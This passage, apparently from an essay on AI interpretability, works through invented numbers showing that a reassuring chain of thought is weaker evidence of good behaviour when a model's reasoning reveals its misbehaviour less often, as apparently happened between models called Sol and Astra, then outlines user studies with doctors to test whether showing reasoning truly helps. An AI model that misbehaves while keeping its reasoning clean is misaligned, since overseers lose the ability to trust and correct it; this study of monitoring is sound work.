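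This makes a reassuring chain of thought weaker evidence that the model behaved well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 percent of tasks and that its reasoning reveals this 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. In 100 tasks, a reader will find nothing suspicious in 91, and the model will have misbehaved in one of those, or about 1.1 percent. If its reasoning reveals misbehaviour only half the time, the reader will find nothing suspicious in 95, and the model will have misbehaved in five of those, or about 5.3 percent. Because there are no false alarms, an incriminating sentence is equally good evidence of misbehaviour in both cases.

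The causal link between a model misbehaving and writing about it can be more or less stable. It seems to have weakened between Sol and Astra, so an engineer who relied on experience with Sol would be too confident that Astra had behaved well when it wrote nothing about misbehaving.

### What a fair test would measure

A test of pragmatic intelligibility has to start with particular users and a particular task, such as doctors deciding when to overrule *deep patient* at the hospital that wants to use it. Researchers could give three groups of doctors the same predictions. One group would see only the predictions, another would also see the model's internal steps, and the third would get an equally long text that contains nothing useful. The third group is needed because people tend to like explanations with added detail even when the detail is irrelevant. Enough of the predictions should be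 wrong that a doctor who trusts all of them does badly, as in the experiment with exam problems.

Researchers should ask about understanding and score it separately from performance. In the study for *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that displays models' reasoning as diagrams, participants summarised the model's strategy, looked for unnecessary steps and, as a separate task, judged whether its answer was right. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares two kinds of written reasoning, measuring what people think of them and how well people check and correct answers. Both groups see some reasoning, so the experiment can show which kind works better but not whether either is better than no reasoning.

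To test DiMarco's concern, the doctors would also have to judge how stable the model's performance is. Before seeing any results, they could predict which kinds of patient the model would get wrong at another hospital. The researchers would then compare these predictions with the model's actual errors there. Of the experiments above, the one with the three-bathroom flat comes closest, but its participants only had to price the flat, not predict where else the model would fail.

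To test for wishful intelligibility, the researchers also need to measure how much the doctors expect the steps to help. Suppose the model makes 20 errors. The doctors who see the steps expect to catch 15 of them, and think they would have caught only 10 without the steps. In fact they catch 11, and the doctors who don't see the steps catch 10. The steps helped them catch one more error, but they expected five more. The researchers could then show the doctors these results and repeat the test with new patients to see whether their expectations become more accurate.
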